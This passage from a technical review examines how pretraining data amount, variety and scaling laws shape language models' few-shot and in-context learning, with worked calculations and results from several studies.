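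Direction also affects the few-shot gain. When Briakou and colleagues asked the full PaLM model to translate out of English without demonstrations, it wrote in the right language only 69% of the time and scored 31.1 chrF on average. Writing the language label in the target language, such as "Français:" instead of "French:", raised these figures to 97% and 45.0. With five demonstrations, the model scored 50.3 with either label, so the few-shot gain was 19.2 points with the English label and 5.3 with the target-language label. A model that learns to recognize the English label during training could lose most of its few-shot gain without translating any worse.

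The metric changes the shape of the curve as well. One of Shao and colleagues' examples is "He's a hero to his kids and his wife". The model trained on the full text translated it as "Er ist ein Held für seine Kinder und seine Frau", while the one without bilingual documents wrote "Familie" (family) instead of "Kinder" (kids). Taking the first translation as the reference, and leaving out punctuation, the second has:

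```
1-word sequences:  9 of 10 match
2-word sequences:  7 of 9 match
3-word sequences:  5 of 8 match
4-word sequences:  3 of 7 match
BLEU = (9/10 x 7/9 x 5/8 x 3/7)^(1/4) = 0.66
```

One changed word lowers the score from 100 to 66. Even a perfect synonym would lower it that much, because BLEU only compares strings. Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation, so they can give a high score to different wording with the same meaning. They also don't require four correct words in a row, so they would probably have shown some progress earlier in Huang and colleagues' run and a less sudden rise between 20 and 80 billion tokens.

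The two kinds of score also have different scales. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models, artificial code-switching raised BLEU from 18.4 to 21.8 and COMET from 73.2 to 76.9. Both rose by about 3.5 points, which is a 19% increase for BLEU but only 5% for COMET. Gains per doubling in BLEU and COMET are therefore not comparable, even for the same translations.

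## Where do the gains flatten, and why?

HyperCLOVA's few-shot score on film reviews barely changed between 56 and 150 billion unique tokens, while ZGCM-1 was still improving on exam questions after 4 trillion tokens. To predict where a curve levels off, researchers have fitted formulas that calculate a task score from parameter and token counts, much as the loss law does for pretraining loss. These formulas can estimate the gain from doubling the tokens again, but they don't explain why the gains shrink. The model may be too small, the test may have a ceiling, the learning rate may still be high, or the training text may not suit the task.

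### From tokens to loss to errors

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web corpora, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. They predict task performance in two steps. A version of the loss law first gives the loss L for a model's size and token count. A second formula then turns the loss into the share of wrong answers, averaged over many tasks:

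error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. When the loss is very high, the exponential is close to zero and the error is about ε. As the loss falls, the exponential grows, so each further nat of loss reduction lowers the error more than the last.

This works against the slowdown in the loss. Under the re-estimated loss law, each doubling of the tokens lowers the loss by 22% less than the doubling before. Suppose γ is 2. Going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.10 nats, after which each further nat removes 22% more errors. The two effects nearly cancel, so the next doubling removes almost as many errors as this one. Going from 1 to 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.019 nats, after which each further nat removes 4% more errors, so the next doubling removes about 20% fewer. With tokens on a logarithmic axis, the score would rise almost in a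 straight line at first and then flatten.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the error formula to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The fitted formula predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on 138 billion tokens, to within 1 percentage point. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as training the six small ones together.

The average covers 17 of the 46 tasks they tested, some with demonstrations and some without. They kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance on it. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it leaves out every task that small models can't do.

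### Laws that skip the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit the score directly:

−ln Q = A/N^a + B/D^b

N and D mean the same as in the loss law, and the four constants differ between benchmarks. Q is the score after a correction for guessing:

Q = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For multiple-choice tests, chance was estimated by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. The estimate for ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC science questions, was 29.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

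They chose the logarithm because real curves are often S-shaped, with progress that speeds up before it slows down. A plain power law for the score could only slow down. The logarithm also makes the formula easy to interpret, because the same law can be written as a product:

Q = e^(−A/N^a) × e^(−B/D^b)

The first factor depends only on the model's size and is the highest score the model could reach with unlimited text. The second is the fraction of that score the model reaches after training on D tokens.

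The law covers 130 training runs with up to 17.6 billion parameters, up to 357 billion tokens, and 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. To test it, Krajewski and colleagues set aside the runs with the most compute and all those with 160 tokens per parameter. The predictions for these runs were off by 1.8 percentage points on average, or 6.4% of the score.

They also compared predicting the score directly with predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss. The direct method used a simpler law, based on compute alone, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. Its predictions for the largest models were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points for the two-step methods. The two-step methods often fitted the smaller models well but extrapolated badly, probably because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

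Tests that require a written solution need a different measure. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used the pass rate, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right:

−ln(pass rate) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

All five constants depend on k. The data come from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints up to 300 billion tokens. Each model attempted 128 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 128 competition maths problems from MATH.

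Schaeffer and colleagues then predicted the largest model's GSM8K result from models trained with less compute. Predictions based on compute alone had a relative error of about 10% for 1 and 100 attempts if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. Predictions based on parameters and tokens were slightly more accurate for small numbers of attempts.

A 10% error in the logarithm of the pass rate can be a much larger error in the pass rate itself. If the true pass rate is 2%, its negative logarithm is 3.9. A 10% error changes this by 0.39, so the predicted pass rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.0%.

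### Where another doubling adds less than one point

The published constants for ARC-Easy make it possible to calculate where its curve flattens. They are A = 1,533, a = 0.3749, B = 2,923 and b = 0.3812. For a model with 1 billion parameters:

```
Size term:                    1,533 / (1 billion)^0.3749   = 0.648
Token term at 260 billion:    2,923 / (260 billion)^0.3812 = 0.130
Score at 260 billion:   0.292 + 0.708 x e^(-0.648 - 0.130) = 61.7%

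Token term at 520 billion:    2,923 / (520 billion)^0.3812 = 0.100
Score at 520 billion:   0.292 + 0.708 x e^(-0.648 - 0.100) = 62.7%
```

This doubling adds just under one point, and later ones add less. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size term is 0.312 and the gain falls below one point at about 690 billion tokens. The table gives the predicted scores at several token counts, with the gain from the next doubling in brackets:

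| Tokens processed | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 55.4% (2.2) | 65.8% (3.1) |
| 80 billion | 59.4% (1.5) | 71.4% (2.1) |
| 320 billion | 62.0% (0.9) | 75.1% (1.3) |
| 1,280 billion | 63.7% (0.6) | 77.5% (0.8) |
| Unlimited | 66.2% | 81.0% |

The larger model needs more tokens to reach the one-point mark because the same improvement in the token factor multiplies a higher maximum. It needs fewer tokens per parameter, however, at about 100 compared with 260 for the smaller model.

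Both results extrapolate beyond the runs used for the fit. The longest run for a model of about 1 billion parameters used 163 billion tokens. At about 7 billion parameters, the longest runs used 137 billion tokens for a 7.05-billion-parameter model and 258 billion for a slightly smaller one. The average error of 1.8 points is also larger than the one-point gain in question. The thresholds could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

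The task matters more than this uncertainty. With the constants for TriviaQA, a 7-billion-parameter model at 690 billion tokens would still gain 3.1 points from the next doubling of tokens. Counting the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question implies a similar gain of about 3 points, although that estimate came from a much larger model. The law predicts that the gain per doubling on TriviaQA would fall to one point at about 22 trillion tokens. That extrapolates much too far to trust, but it fits the earlier evidence that recall keeps improving as models learn rarer facts.

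### How often the fits fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results of Gadre and colleagues and examined all 46 tasks separately. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- Scores got worse as the loss fell.
- Scores changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
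- Scores improved, but with too much noise for a reliable fit.
- Scores showed no trend.
- Scores stayed low and then rose abruptly.

This is compatible with the accurate prediction for the 17-task average, because Gadre and colleagues had selected those tasks for a clear signal and errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average. They also acknowledged that individual tasks are harder to predict. Krajewski and colleagues similarly found that their compute law was off by an average of 2.0 points on individual benchmarks, but by 1.2 points on the average score over ten of them.

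The models' small size probably also contributed to the low success rate. Of the 104 models, 95 had fewer than half a billion parameters, and models that small score near chance on many tests. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted their compute law, they left out every score less than 5 points above chance. They also used larger models and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks instead of 46 varied tasks. A law that works well under these conditions can still be useless for a task on which every available model fails.

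On the invented-language test, for example, OLMo-2-7B scored no better than chance during its first trillion tokens, so a law fitted to those scores would have had no rise to extrapolate.

Even when a task follows a smooth curve, that curve may not hold in another experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' models with 200 checkpoints from another project, measuring the loss of both groups on the same web text. The two groups showed different trends on three of the ten tasks they shared. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first group but improved smoothly in the second. Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer options per question, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group covered only a narrow range of losses and showed no trend, while the first covered a wider range and did show one.

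The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. Models trained on two different web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag when Lourie and colleagues measured their loss on C4. When they measured the loss on programming code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which corpus looked better.

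This last problem affects only laws that use the loss to predict scores, because a token count doesn't depend on the validation text. But a direct law still depends on the training text. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with C4 alone and found smooth curves on eight of their 12 benchmarks, but scores on maths and code stayed at chance.

### Is the model too small?

Under Krajewski and colleagues' law for ARC-Easy, a model's size limits its score, however many tokens it is trained on. A model with 1 billion parameters can't exceed 66.2%, and at 260 billion tokens it is 4.5 points below that limit. Doubling the tokens would add 1.0 point, while doubling the parameters would add 5.2. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 690 billion tokens, doubling the tokens would add 1.0 point and doubling the parameters 3.5.

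This limit can be hard to see in a chart of scores against compute, because developers usually increase parameters along with tokens. In this law, doubling both shrinks each term by about 23%. Scores can therefore keep rising as models get larger, even though each model's curve would flatten with more text.

If a model stalls because it is too small, a larger model trained on the same text should keep improving over the range of token counts where the smaller one stalled. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison because it includes models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages.

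When tested without demonstrations on six multiple-choice tests, the 1-billion-parameter model raised its average score from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, but gained less than one point more by 160 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for slightly longer but also levelled off by 320 billion. Qi and colleagues place the plateau at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

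The effect of size was clearest in mathematics. Before testing it, Qi and colleagues gave each model another 50 billion tokens of training, mostly on mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. These are the average scores on two sets of maths problems, by the amount of original pretraining:

| Original pretraining | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 11.3% |
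| 160 billion tokens | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| 320 billion tokens | 14.1% | not reported |

Between 80 and 160 billion tokens, the smaller model hardly improved, while the larger one almost doubled its score. This suggests that the smaller model was limited by its size. Oddly, though, the larger model scored no better than the smaller one at 80 billion tokens. Each score also comes from a single training run. The scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the models learn from a prompt.

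### Does the test have a ceiling?

Some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Krajewski and colleagues tried to estimate such ceilings by adding a constant E to their compute law, which makes the maximum score e^(−E).

For seven of the 12 benchmarks, including ARC-Easy and TriviaQA, the best fit still had a ceiling of 100%. The ceiling was 90% for PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, 91% for HellaSwag, and 95% for LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. On PIQA, including the ceiling reduced the fit's average error for the largest models from 1.5 points to 0.2.

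Adding a ceiling can improve a prediction without proving that the ceiling is real. On WebQuestions, it reduced the prediction error from 1.7 points to 0.3, but the estimated maximum was only 51%. Krajewski and colleagues consider this maximum unlikely to be correct, because the scores used to estimate it were still far from perfect. Over a short range, a curve approaching a ceiling can look much like one that is just rising slowly.

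The Pythia results show that a fitted ceiling can be misleading. For a single attempt at each GSM8K problem, Schaeffer and colleagues' compute law has an E of about 2, which implies a maximum pass rate of about 14%. Their law with parameters and tokens, fitted to the same models and problems, has an E of 3.87, which implies a maximum of about 2%. Neither number can be a limit of GSM8K itself, since Krajewski and colleagues' law gives about 61% for their largest model, whose training text included a large share of mathematical reasoning.

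The direct test of whether wrong labels cause a plateau is to check the questions that strong models miss, correct the faulty labels, and score the models again. Qi and colleagues used GSM8K-Platinum, a version of GSM8K with such corrections. If wrong labels are the cause, the plateau should rise after the corrections, and other strong models should stall at about the same score on the original test. Wrong labels would not explain a plateau at 60% on a test where other models score 90%.

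### Is the learning rate still high?

Qi and colleagues measured how much a checkpoint's high learning rate lowers its scores. They compared models trained on complete schedules of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints at the same token counts from a run planned for 160 billion.

The first column of scores is the average on the six multiple-choice tests. The others are for the two easiest levels of MATH, after fine-tuning, and give the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts:

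| Model | Multiple choice | MATH, level 1 | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

The checkpoints scored lower than the full runs on every measure, but on the multiple-choice tests the gap was only 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is about a tenth of the 2.95 points a full run gained from 20 to 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints gained 2.99 points over the same range, so the high learning rate lowered the curve for these tests slightly without flattening it.

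In mathematics, the gap was much larger and the curves had different shapes. The full runs scored about the same at 20 and 40 billion tokens, while the checkpoints got worse. Someone with only the checkpoints might conclude that more pretraining harmed the model's mathematics. But the models were fine-tuned between pretraining and the test, so the checkpoints may have scored lower because they responded less well to fine-tuning rather than because they knew less. There is also only one run of each kind.

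These results support Qi and colleagues' warning against using a checkpoint in place of a fully trained model. The error was small for ordinary multiple-choice scores, so some checkpoint curves are still useful. But none of these tests used demonstrations, so the error could be different for few-shot scores.

Developers can test whether a high learning rate explains a plateau by taking a checkpoint from the flat part of the curve and training it briefly on the same kind of text while lowering the learning rate. If the score jumps, the schedule caused at least part of the plateau. A slowdown like ZGCM-1's on MMLU is hard to interpret without this test, because the model's learning rate stayed constant and lowering it might have raised the score.

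### Does the training text suit the task?

A model's score on a task can stay flat for a very long time if its training text contains little of what the task requires. Krajewski and colleagues' C4 models, for example, never learned maths or code. With the team's main mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning, maths and code scores rose predictably. The architecture and training method were the same, so the text must account for most of the difference.

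Qi and colleagues changed the text after pretraining instead. They took a 1-billion-parameter model that had processed 160 billion tokens of web pages, at which point its general scores had nearly stopped rising. They then trained it on another 50 billion tokens with different shares of mathematical text. After fine-tuning, the models had these scores on GSM8K-Platinum:

| Additional training | Score |
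|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| 50 billion tokens of mathematical text | 19.3% |
| 48.4 billion mathematical, 1.6 billion general | 16.2% |
| 42 billion mathematical, 8 billion general | 21.0% |
| 34 billion mathematical, 16 billion general | 15.2% |

The extra training increased the total number of tokens by less than a third but more than doubled the score in every case. The same amount of ordinary web text probably wouldn't have done this. The differences between the four mixtures are less convincing. Qi and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of general text works best, but the scores go down, up and down again as its share rises, which could be variation between runs.

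However, the model's scores on the general multiple-choice tests fell as it processed more mathematical text. Mixing in 8 billion tokens of general text reduced this decline. A new mixture can therefore end a plateau on one task while lowering scores on another.

Developers often change the training text and lower the learning rate at the same time. Both changed in MiniCPM-2B's second training stage, so we can't tell from the late rise in its few-shot classification score which change helped. Separating the two effects would require four training runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of old or new text and constant or falling learning rate.

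### From 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens

Two versions of OLMo-2-1B seem to show that a small model gains little from a very long training run. The version trained on 210 billion tokens reportedly averaged 43.0% on standard benchmarks, while the original, trained on 4 trillion, averaged 45.8%. That is 2.8 points for 19 times as many tokens, or about 0.7 points per doubling.

However, the runs differ in more than length. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained the shorter version to study ten separate questions, such as how models memorize text. They used the original model's learning rate for the first 90,000 steps and then lowered it to zero over the last 10,000, which benefited the shorter run. If the original model's learning rate was still above zero at 4 trillion tokens, its score understates what the extra text could have added.

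Bordt and Pawelczyk also changed 1.8% of the training text. Some of the new text contained benchmark questions with their correct answers, and some synthetic maths problems. They found that the model scored about 1 point too high on benchmark questions it had seen four times, and 19 points too high on those it had seen 144 times. If any of these questions counted towards the 43.0% average, they raised the shorter run's score. Other changes, such as adding noise to some of the text, could have lowered the score, but Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the experiments had little effect on the model's overall performance.

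The two clearest differences both favour the shorter run, so the true gain from the additional 3.8 trillion tokens may well be more than 2.8 points, though probably not much more. The law for ARC-Easy gives a gain of 3.5 points over the same range for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or 0.8 points per doubling, but 4 trillion tokens is more than ten times as many as in any run used to fit the law.

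## Does variety in the text matter more than its amount?

A larger random sample of web text contains more kinds of text as well as more tokens, so researchers can't determine which of the two helps by changing only the size of the corpus. With generated data, they can change variety and amount separately. In small transformers trained on such data, whether a model learns from its context at all depends largely on variety, and longer training on data with too little variety can make in-context learning worse.

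### Rare items that come in clusters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight labelled drawings followed by one without a label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the pairing. In some sequences, called bursty, the last character also appeared three times among the labelled drawings, so the model could instead copy its label from the context.

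Two tests showed which strategy a model used. In the first, the context showed two characters that were absent from training, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to them. The model had to use the context to beat the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, the character to be labeled did not appear in the context, so the model had to recall its label from training.

Models did better on the first test and generally worse on the second when the training data had any of these properties:

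- A larger share of the sequences was bursty.
- There were more characters, so each one was rarer. In-context learning improved from 100 characters to 1,600, and again with 12,800.
- Each character had several possible labels, only one of which applied within a sequence.
- The drawings of a character varied more.

Even after the same number of exposures per character, the model with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorize them, so seeing each character less often doesn't fully explain the effect of having more characters. The result for 12,800 is less clear because Chan and colleagues made the extra characters by rotating and flipping the originals. This gave symmetrical characters several labels, which also encourages in-context learning.

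Most of these models either used the context or memorized, but language models do both. Chan and colleagues trained a model that did both by making some characters much more common than others. The frequency of the r-th most common character was proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the model used only the context. With α = 1, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up about 29% of all draws. The model memorized those ten and still learned new characters from the context. With α = 2, the top ten make up 94% of draws, so memorizing them is nearly enough. Word frequencies in natural languages have an α of about 1, though the best α for getting both abilities may depend on the training setup.

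Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the first test. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that in-context learning takes much more training to appear, or never appears, without rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes.

### How many tasks does a model need?

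Copying a label is a very simple use of context. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers tasks that require a calculation. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A demonstration consists of eight random inputs, x, and the answer

y = w · x + noise

which multiplies each input by the matching number in w and adds up the results. The noise has a variance, σ², of 0.25. A sequence has 16 such pairs, all from the same task, and the model predicts each answer from the pairs before it.

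The training data contained a fixed number of tasks, M. A model can approach such data in two ways. The memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of the M training tasks. It takes a weighted average of their lists, where the weight of each task is

e^(−(sum of its squared errors on the demonstrations) / 2σ²)

Ridge regression makes no use of the training tasks and calculates a new list from the demonstrations:

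w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, y the answers, and the σ²I term (I is the identity matrix) pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise. With one number per task instead of eight, the difference looks like this:

```
Training tasks: y = x and y = -x     New task: y = 2x
Demonstrations: (1, 2) and (2, 4)    Noise variance: 0.25

Memorizing predictor
  errors of y = x:   (2 - 1)^2 + (4 - 2)^2 = 5     weight e^(-10)
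  errors of y = -x:  (2 + 1)^2 + (4 + 2)^2 = 45    weight e^(-90)
  estimate: y = 1.00x

Ridge regression
  (1 x 2 + 2 x 4) / (1^2 + 2^2 + 0.25) = 10 / 5.25
  estimate: y = 1.90x
```

With up to about 64 training tasks, the models matched the memorizing predictor, which gives the lowest possible loss on those tasks, and did badly on new ones. With more training tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and got better at new tasks, even though memorizing would have lowered their training loss further.

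When Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences without adding tasks, the effect depended on how many tasks there were. With up to 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴), more data pushed the models towards memorizing the training tasks, but with 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more, it pushed them towards ridge regression, so they got better at tasks they had never seen. In the shortest runs, of 128 million sequences, each task appeared about 7,800 times when there were 16,384 tasks and 3,900 times when there were 32,768.

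The threshold varied with the setup. A smaller transformer needed only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less capacity to memorize. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat. Lists of 16 and 32 numbers raised it to roughly 33,000 and 66,000 tasks, about in proportion to their length.

Even below the threshold, the smaller transformers first approached ridge regression and then drifted towards memorizing. For most task counts, the training step at which they came closest to ridge regression was proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling M delayed that point by about 39%.

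### In-context learning that fades

This pattern, in which a model first gains in-context learning and then loses it, is called transience. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found it in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by training on the Omniglot sequences for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as many as in the original experiments. Every sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the answer. Even so, accuracy with new labels rose and then fell, while the model slowly memorized the training labels. The training loss kept falling throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

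More variety slowed the decline in in-context learning. Of two datasets with 256,000 drawings each, the one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each led to a higher peak and a slower decline than the one with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. Skewed frequencies with α = 1 delayed the peak and made the decline gradual, but with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect.

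L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, kept in-context learning from fading for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the models. With the penalty, the models also memorized little or nothing, and too strong a penalty brought the fading back.

### Competition, cooperation or underfitting?

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer transformer to see what replaces in-context learning. By the end of training, the model had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it could output that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the context. When the two labels in the context were swapped, the model followed the swap early in training but did not follow it at the end.

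Both strategies use heads in the second layer to copy a label from the context. In-context learning also needs heads in the first layer to link each label to the character before it, whereas in the later strategy these heads attend to the label itself. The strategies therefore compete for the first layer, although they support each other in the second.

To test this cooperation, the researchers trained a model on sequences with new random labels each time, which made memorizing useless. The model learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights of a model that had already switched to the later strategy. So in-context learning appeared more easily in data that also allowed memorizing.

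A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why it then fades:

loss = (C + μ) × M + α × overlap

C is the error that better in-context learning could remove, M is the error of the later strategy, and the last term penalizes using both in the first layer (α sets the strength of the penalty). μ is the error that in-context learning can't remove, because the drawing in the context differs from the one the model has to label. If μ is above zero, only the later strategy can bring the loss to zero. If μ is zero, the faster strategy, in-context learning, prevails. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting the identical drawing in the context, and in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer transformer.

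Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain fading without competing parts. They studied the regression tasks with kernel machines, which combine fixed features and can't develop anything like an induction head. These models still generalized first and memorized later. Turnbull and Simon show that they learn the memorizing predictor piece by piece, starting with the simplest terms:

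1. The model predicts from the average of the training tasks.
2. It adds a term that sums yᵢxᵢ over the demonstrations. This estimates the list w for any task, including new ones, and comes close to ridge regression.
3. It adds more complex terms, which pull its estimate towards the nearest training task.

On this view, a model generalizes because it still underfits its training data, and with more data of the same kind it eventually learns to memorize instead.

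Step 2 depends on the average and spread of the training tasks, while step 3 depends on finer details of their distribution, so a few well-chosen tasks should be enough for step 2. For lists of three numbers, the tasks (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. With four tasks that met these conditions and 96 demonstrations per sequence, a model with fixed features handled new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorizing after a billion samples. The number of demonstrations also matters. With L demonstrations and lists of d numbers, the term in step 2 recovers only a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the best solution, which is 96% in this experiment but 64% for 16 demonstrations and lists of eight numbers.

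Turnbull and Simon tested transformers on 256 tasks, far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. When they chose tasks whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) matched that of a normal distribution, the model kept generalizing throughout training, but with ordinary random tasks it began to memorize. The number of tasks is therefore only a rough measure of variety. Adding random tasks helps largely because it makes their overall distribution more even.

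The underfitting account shows that in-context learning can fade without competition between circuits, but it covers only linear regression. For the Omniglot models, the layer-swapping experiments are direct evidence that shared and competing parts matter. Both accounts may be right for the tasks they cover.

### Has this happened in language models?

Researchers have shown fading in models trained on ordinary text, but only for a narrow ability. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied checkpoints of MultiBERTs, which learn to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors, then used a simple classifier to test whether the model's internal state showed which was the noun. Because the vectors were random, the model could identify the noun only from the rest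 of the sentence.

Accuracy rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end. The models also came to rely more on the words themselves than on their positions, so in "The happy is dog" they increasingly treated "dog" as the noun. Anand and colleagues report the same decline with random vectors in Pythia-1.4B. In their small synthetic models, the ability to handle random vectors faded even where the models still used context for familiar words.

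This test involves no demonstrations, and few-shot scores have not shown a similar decline. Accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising over 300 billion tokens of training, and the sudden drops that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo 3 reversed at later checkpoints. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in language delay fading, and that weight decay may prevent it. Another likely reason is that their default model saw the same 32,000 drawings repeatedly, whereas most language models see most of their text only once or a few times.

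Competition between strategies is also only part of the explanation in language models. In *From Copying to Composition*, researchers penalized ten SmolLM2-360M heads that favoured copying the closest example in the invented-language task. The heads almost stopped attending to that example's ending, but the model still never wrote the right combination.

### Removing patterns from real text

Ordinary text contains phrases that follow the same template, even though it rarely contains lists of questions and answers. An article might include "the museum opened in 1952" and, a page later, "the library closed in 1987". *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls such pairs parallel structures and tests how much in-context learning depends on them.

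To find the pairs, Chen and colleagues trained a small model for one step on earlier phrases in a passage. If this made the last token of a later phrase more predictable, the phrases probably had something in common. The paired phrases were an average of 343 tokens apart. The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued to train GPT-2 models on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, including changing a verb's tense and copying words, with 64 to 128 demonstrations.

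The table gives average accuracy in points above chance for three of the four model sizes:

| Parameters | Original text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Breaking parallel structures reduced accuracy by an average of 51.1% across all four model sizes, compared with 1.5% for replacing the same number of random tokens. The effect was smaller but still large in the bigger models, which lost 37 to 38%, or 42 to 43% compared with the versions trained on random replacements.

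Exact repetition accounts for only part of the effect of parallel structures. When Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases intact and broke the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 37.9%, and even the ability to copy fell by 81.8%. Breaking other links between distant parts of a text reduced accuracy by 17.5%.

The models had not become worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, their accuracy was within half a point of that of the models trained on random replacements. Fine-tuning also removed most of the differences between the HyperCLOVA models.

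The experiment's main weakness is that the models had already learned to use context before it began. The random endings then taught them that familiar patterns were unreliable. A model that never saw parallel structures might lose less, or might never develop the ability to use context, and only training from scratch could show which.

Han and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, looked for pretraining documents that help in-context learning. They selected text that would change the model's weights in a similar way to training on few-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that this text contained more rare tokens than ordinary text, but they don't say how many more. The finding fits the Omniglot experiments, in which rare items made models more likely to use the context, but it doesn't show that rare tokens make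 the documents useful.

### Tasks, examples and demonstrations

The amount of training data can grow through more tasks or through more examples of each. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, separate the two in a theoretical bound. For T training tasks, N examples of each, and k demonstrations in the prompt, the error above that of the best possible predictor of the same type is at most proportional to

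T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d)

leaving out a smaller term. Here d is the number of values in one example, including the answer, and s measures how complex the range of tasks is. More examples can't reduce the first term, and more pretraining of any kind can't reduce the third.

With a fixed budget of B = T × N examples, the bound is lowest if T grows as B^(s/(s+d)) and N as B^(d/(s+d)), so the number of tasks should grow faster than the number of examples per task whenever s is larger than d. If s is 6, d is 3 and the budget grows a thousandfold, the best split is 100 times as many tasks and 10 times as many examples of each, which reduces the first two terms by 54%. Using the whole increase for more examples of the same tasks would leave the first term unchanged.

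If the test tasks come from a different range than the training tasks, the bound has another term, proportional to the distance between the two ranges. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't remove this term. Riechers and colleagues likewise argue that performance on any task depends on the mix of tasks in pretraining.

These are upper limits on the error and don't predict actual scores. For example, the bound always falls as N grows, but Raventós and colleagues found that more examples of too few tasks made models worse at new ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a similar difference in a simpler theoretical model, where more demonstrations at test time always lower the error but longer training sequences don't always.

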